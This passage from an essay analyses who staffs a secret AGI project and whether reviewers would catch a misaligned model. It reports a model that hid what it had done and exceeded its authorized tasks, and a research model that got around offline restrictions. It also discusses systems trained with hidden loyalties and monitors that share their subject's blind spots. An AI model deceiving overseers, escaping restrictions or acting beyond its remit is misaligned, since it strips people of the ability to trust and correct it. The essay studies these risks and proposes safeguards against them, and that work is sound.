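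The last column assumes that half of all problems fall into a blind spot shared by every reviewer, so nobody objects to them. Each reviewer is twice as likely to object to the other half, which leaves their overall rate unchanged. If ten reviewers each object to 20% of problems, at least one of them objects to only half of the problems, and a hundred reviewers would do no better. A manager who tested the reviewers one at a time would find the same objection rates as without the blind spot.

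An objection doesn't guarantee a delay. If leaders agree to a delay after half of all objections, the chances of a delay with the independent teams in the table are 45%, 20% and 11%.

### Kokotajlo on secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, made the best-developed case against secret AI projects in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months to announce new capabilities, and predicted that the developers of AGI would stay silent for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and attempts to shut them down.

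Under those conditions, Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be assigned to check whether the latest systems are trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to act on. The officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the decision-makers believe is aligned.

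Kokotajlo compares the position of people inside an AGI project with a moment in the Manhattan Project, when some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation, because no known laws predict what goals a model will acquire in training. He worries most about failures in which the system tries to stop people from noticing what has gone wrong. A second reviewer may later find evidence of an ordinary bug, but a deceptive system might remove that evidence.

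Nearly all of this argument is about the project's small size and secrecy, so it would still apply if the few dozen people were a random sample of the world's AI researchers. Kokotajlo also describes the decision-makers as biased, and suspects they would want to believe the methods they had approved were sound. But a cautious person who had approved those methods might want the same thing, so this bias doesn't depend on unusual recruitment.

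Character matters directly in only one of the failures he lists. In that case, the system does exactly what its creators wanted, and its behavior reflects their selfishness or carelessness about risk. Staff looking for unintended goals would miss this problem, because the creators intended the goals.

Selection would make the shortage of reviewers worse. If reviewers act independently, 44 who each object to 5% of problems are about as likely to raise an objection to a given problem as ten who each object to 20%. An open field with thousands of researchers can make up for a low rate of objection, but a project with a few dozen reviewers may not. This is a reason to worry about staffing even if selection makes only a modest difference per reviewer. It also suggests that showing the evidence to more people could help as much as finding more scrupulous reviewers, provided the added people don't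 share the same blind spots.

### A release stopped by internal tests

OpenAI provided a real example of the whole sequence in September 2026. The company had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception.

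*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. This is much like the invented false report above. The model also went beyond its authorized tasks without asking for further instructions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and calls OpenAI's decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

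Jain described a trade-off between making OpenAI's new model more persistent and making sure that it did nothing unsafe or unauthorized, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. Leaders of a covert project would face the same trade-off. A persistent model does more work, so any employee who wants to hold it back is also asking the project to give up some of the work it was set up to do.

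People at OpenAI noticed the problem, took it seriously and reported it, and the company accepted a delay. Several of its safety researchers had already left by then, so their departures had not made the company unable to stop. This counts against a strong version of the staffing argument.

The case is weaker evidence about a covert project because journalists and politicians had been watching OpenAI closely since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and a bad release would have harmed its customers and its reputation. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A covert project may never release anything, so its closest equivalent to a release is starting to use a model internally.

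The delay was also only seven weeks. OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Leaders willing to wait that long for a better model might still refuse a two-year delay.

A separate incident eight days before the GPT-6.1 announcement is closer to the covert case because it happened during training. An OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. With a more capable model, that delay could matter a great deal.

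OpenAI had already tightened its internal controls that summer. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring everything such models do, including their written reasoning, and running an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. A covert project could copy both measures in secret, but it would still need honest people to set the evaluation's pass mark and not lower it when a model failed.

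Outsiders could at least compare OpenAI's judgment with a competitor's. In August, OpenAI paused some of its model work days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). One of them may have been wrong, or their models may have posed different risks. Because the disagreement was public, employees, journalists and regulators could ask each company to explain its decision, whereas nobody outside a covert project could ask its leaders why they hadn't paused too.

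### When AI replaces the staff

A project's need for people has always limited what its leaders can do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how advanced AI could remove that limit. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader could replace these people with systems loyal only to him.

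In one of their scenarios, an AI developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers. The system will follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have further ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system then carries out unethical instructions that the engineers might have refused, including instructions to give the next generation of AI a hidden loyalty to the company's leaders. Similarly, a group developing weapons with AI would not need human workers who might expose the plan.

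The scenarios assume AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and they concern people seizing power rather than accidents. They matter for staffing because automation replaces workers who could have declined to join or resigned on principle. As a project automates its work, the filters that attraction-selection-attrition theory describes apply to a smaller share of its workforce.

#### A smaller staff

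Kokotajlo expects automated research to let a secret AGI project involve fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Google's Maven and Dragonfly. Because most of the work would no longer depend on most employees, their traits could matter less, and those of the few people still involved could matter much more.

Suppose, as before, that 10% of people would refuse a dangerous order. A project with 100 employees drawn from that pool is almost certain to include at least one person who would refuse. If automation reduces the staff to five people, chosen at random, the probability falls to 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If the leaders keep the five people they trust most, it may be close to zero. A small project can also be more selective in hiring, since a few posts are easier to fill with people who have little moral aversion to the work.

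#### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could also take over some of the reviewing. A monitoring program has no career to protect and doesn't get used to repeated warnings. It can also read every log, which no human team could. The September incident at OpenAI shows that such a system can raise a useful alarm.

Copies of one AI model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots, so a thousand copies may behave more like one very fast reviewer than a thousand independent ones. If an AI monitor comes from the same family as the model it watches, both may have the same fault. The project's leaders also decide what the monitor looks for and who receives its alarms. When AIs review the work, the character of the staff matters less for the daily checking and more for deciding what to check.

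### Objections to the staffing argument

A covert project might not have a reckless or obedient staff, and if it did, they might still be careful with advanced AI. There are three main reasons to think so.

#### Staff would share the danger

An AI system that escaped human control could kill the people who built it along with everyone else. Like a submarine crew living beside a reactor, they would have a selfish reason to report a warning sign, even if they were indifferent to strangers.

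Danger to their own lives gives staff a reason to report safety problems, but only if they believe in the danger, and a project that selects for optimism has fewer people who do. This reason may also be too weak to overcome the fear of punishment, so concern for strangers can decide who reports. Suppose an engineer values his own survival at 1,000, and his report would lower the chance of a fatal disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 10 to him. If he also faces a 20% chance of a punishment he counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss from reporting is 20, and he keeps quiet. If he also values the survival of everyone else at 2,000, the benefit rises to 30 and he reports.

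Leaders have a similar reason for caution. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, host Daniel Filan suggested that fear of misalignment might deter people from plotting to seize power with AI. If a company can build a system that hides its loyalty from outsiders, its leaders should worry that the system is also hiding its real goals from them. Someone with a comfortable life running an AI company might not accept even a 5% chance of that.

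Davidson was not convinced. The leaders could train a system to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests of their own, which the system had never practiced and which might reassure them. He added that they might already have decided to deploy the system for ordinary reasons, and training it to be loyal to them might seem to add little risk.

Filan replied that plotters would want to spread their AI faster and more widely than other companies, which would make any misalignment more dangerous. Davidson accepted this and agreed that leaders worried about misalignment would hesitate. Because this protection depends on how worried the leaders are, their optimism about the risk matters at least as much as their morals.

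#### A defense project may repel few people

Staff may not regard a covert project as wrong. Its leaders could tell recruits that they would be protecting the country from a hostile power, as recruiters for the Manhattan Project did. If most qualified people found that purpose acceptable, few would stay away on moral grounds, and the staff would be much like the qualified population as a whole. The project could even attract unusually conscientious people who wanted to serve.

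This is a serious objection to any claim that a covert AI project must fill up with people who don't mind doing harm. It doesn't apply to the problem of having too few reviewers, and it applies only partly to the worry that staff will be too optimistic about the technology. Someone who thinks the technology is likely to cause a disaster may refuse to build it for any country, unless he thinks a rival would build it more dangerously.

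Presenting the project as national defense could also make reporting harder. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a secret AGI project to bring in the White House, so that the president sees anyone who exposes it as a traitor. A patriotic engineer might keep quiet despite strong scruples, because speaking to Congress would feel like betraying his country.

#### Committed staff may be careful

People who believe in a mission have a strong reason to prevent misalignment, because an AI that doesn't follow orders threatens their plans, whatever those plans are. An engineer who hopes that AI will protect his country has this reason, and so does one who hopes to help his boss seize power.

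The laboratory markets showed that people hired for immoral work may still care about harm, but in those markets reducing harm was cheap and no manager objected.

A committed team would probably respond well to a fault it could repair in a week. Responding well would be harder if the evidence were ambiguous and the only safe response were to stop for a year or permanently. Those who think a rival is close behind may decide that stopping is more dangerous than continuing, and the available evidence does not show how often they would be right.

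### Remedies and secrecy

Several proposals would make safety depend less on the character of a few people. Hastings-Woodhouse examined a scenario in which the US government puts all AGI development into one project under its control. That project would not have to be covert, and many of her proposals assume that Congress knows about it. The table lists some of the main proposals from her, Kokotajlo and others, and whether each is compatible with keeping a project secret.

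| Remedy | Step it mainly helps | Possible while the project stays hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Review by outside researchers | Noticing a problem and taking it seriously | No, except with a few vetted reviewers |
| Required reports of listed capabilities | Taking it seriously and reporting it | Yes, if reports stay inside |
| A formal channel for dissent | Reporting it | Yes |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Reporting it | Yes, but using it may end the secrecy |
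| Authority for any technical employee to pause training | Accepting a delay | Yes |
| A board with legal powers from Congress | Accepting a delay | No |

#### Outside review

Outside review is the most direct way to address a shared blind spot. Suppose ten reviewers each object to 20% of problems, but all of them miss the same half. Adding an eleventh reviewer like them leaves the chance that anyone objects to a given problem at 50%. Adding one outsider who objects to 20% of problems of every kind raises it to 60%, and adding ten such outsiders who judge independently raises it to 95%.

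Kokotajlo proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model that a company still uses internally. The company would also publish a safety case, which sets out the evidence that a system is safe, and let its employees criticize it in public without asking permission. He accepts that openness would help some dangerous people learn things sooner. He used to think that it would also intensify the race between developers, but now believes that even under secrecy, rivals will race almost as hard and foreign spies will learn the secrets, noting that the Soviet Union knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

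Outside review on this scale would end the secrecy. A covert project might instead bring in a few outsiders under strict confidentiality, but its leaders could ignore what they said. The leaders would also choose these reviewers, so the selection that narrowed the staff would narrow this group too.

#### Protected reporting

Reporting rules can work even if nobody changes their beliefs. In the earlier example, the average employee stayed quiet when he thought there was a 41% chance that the model was misaligned. A rule that required staff to report any estimate above 20% would oblige him to speak. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams report at regular intervals, each time training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows any capability on an agreed list. Agreeing on the list in advance makes it harder for an optimist to dismiss a warning.

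Reports can also be sent quickly without becoming public. She suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical information took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

She recommends handling disagreements through a procedure like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examines his technical objection. The employee can appeal, and in her version a representative could speak for him to keep him anonymous. In a project with a few dozen reviewers, though, colleagues might easily guess who had complained.

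American law protects government contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but this protection is uncertain because it is hard to prove a specific danger when experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress could pass such a law without the consent of a covert project's leaders. But an employee would still have to know enough about the project to have something to disclose, and trust the government to protect him even if the president supported the project.

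#### Authority to pause

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting even junior technical staff halt a training run. The employee would tell a designated colleague, who would stop the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become able to manipulate people. The employee would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer halt. Toyota's assembly workers can similarly stop the production line by pulling a cord.

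Authority to pause reverses the usual burden, since one worried person can stop the work and leaders must decide to restart it. In the reviewer example, ten people who each independently object to 5% of problems have a 40% chance of raising at least one objection, but only a 20% chance of causing a delay if leaders ignore half the objections. If each reviewer could pause the work, the chance of at least a short halt would be 40%. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that a saboteur could abuse this power, so longer pauses need approval.

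However, the authority to pause a run helps only if someone uses it. An employee who doesn't notice the false report, or who thinks it is a bug, will not stop the run, and one who expects to lose his job over a false alarm may wait. Internal remedies reduce the harm that an unusual staff can do, but they still depend on that staff to carry them out.

#### What a covert project would accept

If the leaders of a covert project fear their own AI, they have good reason to adopt careful tests and monitoring, and perhaps to give someone authority to pause the work. But because they also fear exposure, they have an equally good reason to reject outside researchers and a board that answers to Congress. They would therefore probably prefer internal safeguards, which they could weaken when a deadline approaches.

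Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, but argues that one leader could not remove others, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. It says all the safeguards need to be in place before AI becomes capable enough to help with a coup. Kokotajlo similarly wants company heads to publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, and reporting rules that would make it impossible to train it secretly without breaking those promises.

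While a known company still has employees, customers and regulators who would notice a broken promise, these measures make it harder for the company to become covert. They would do much less to restrain a project that a government had hidden from the start.
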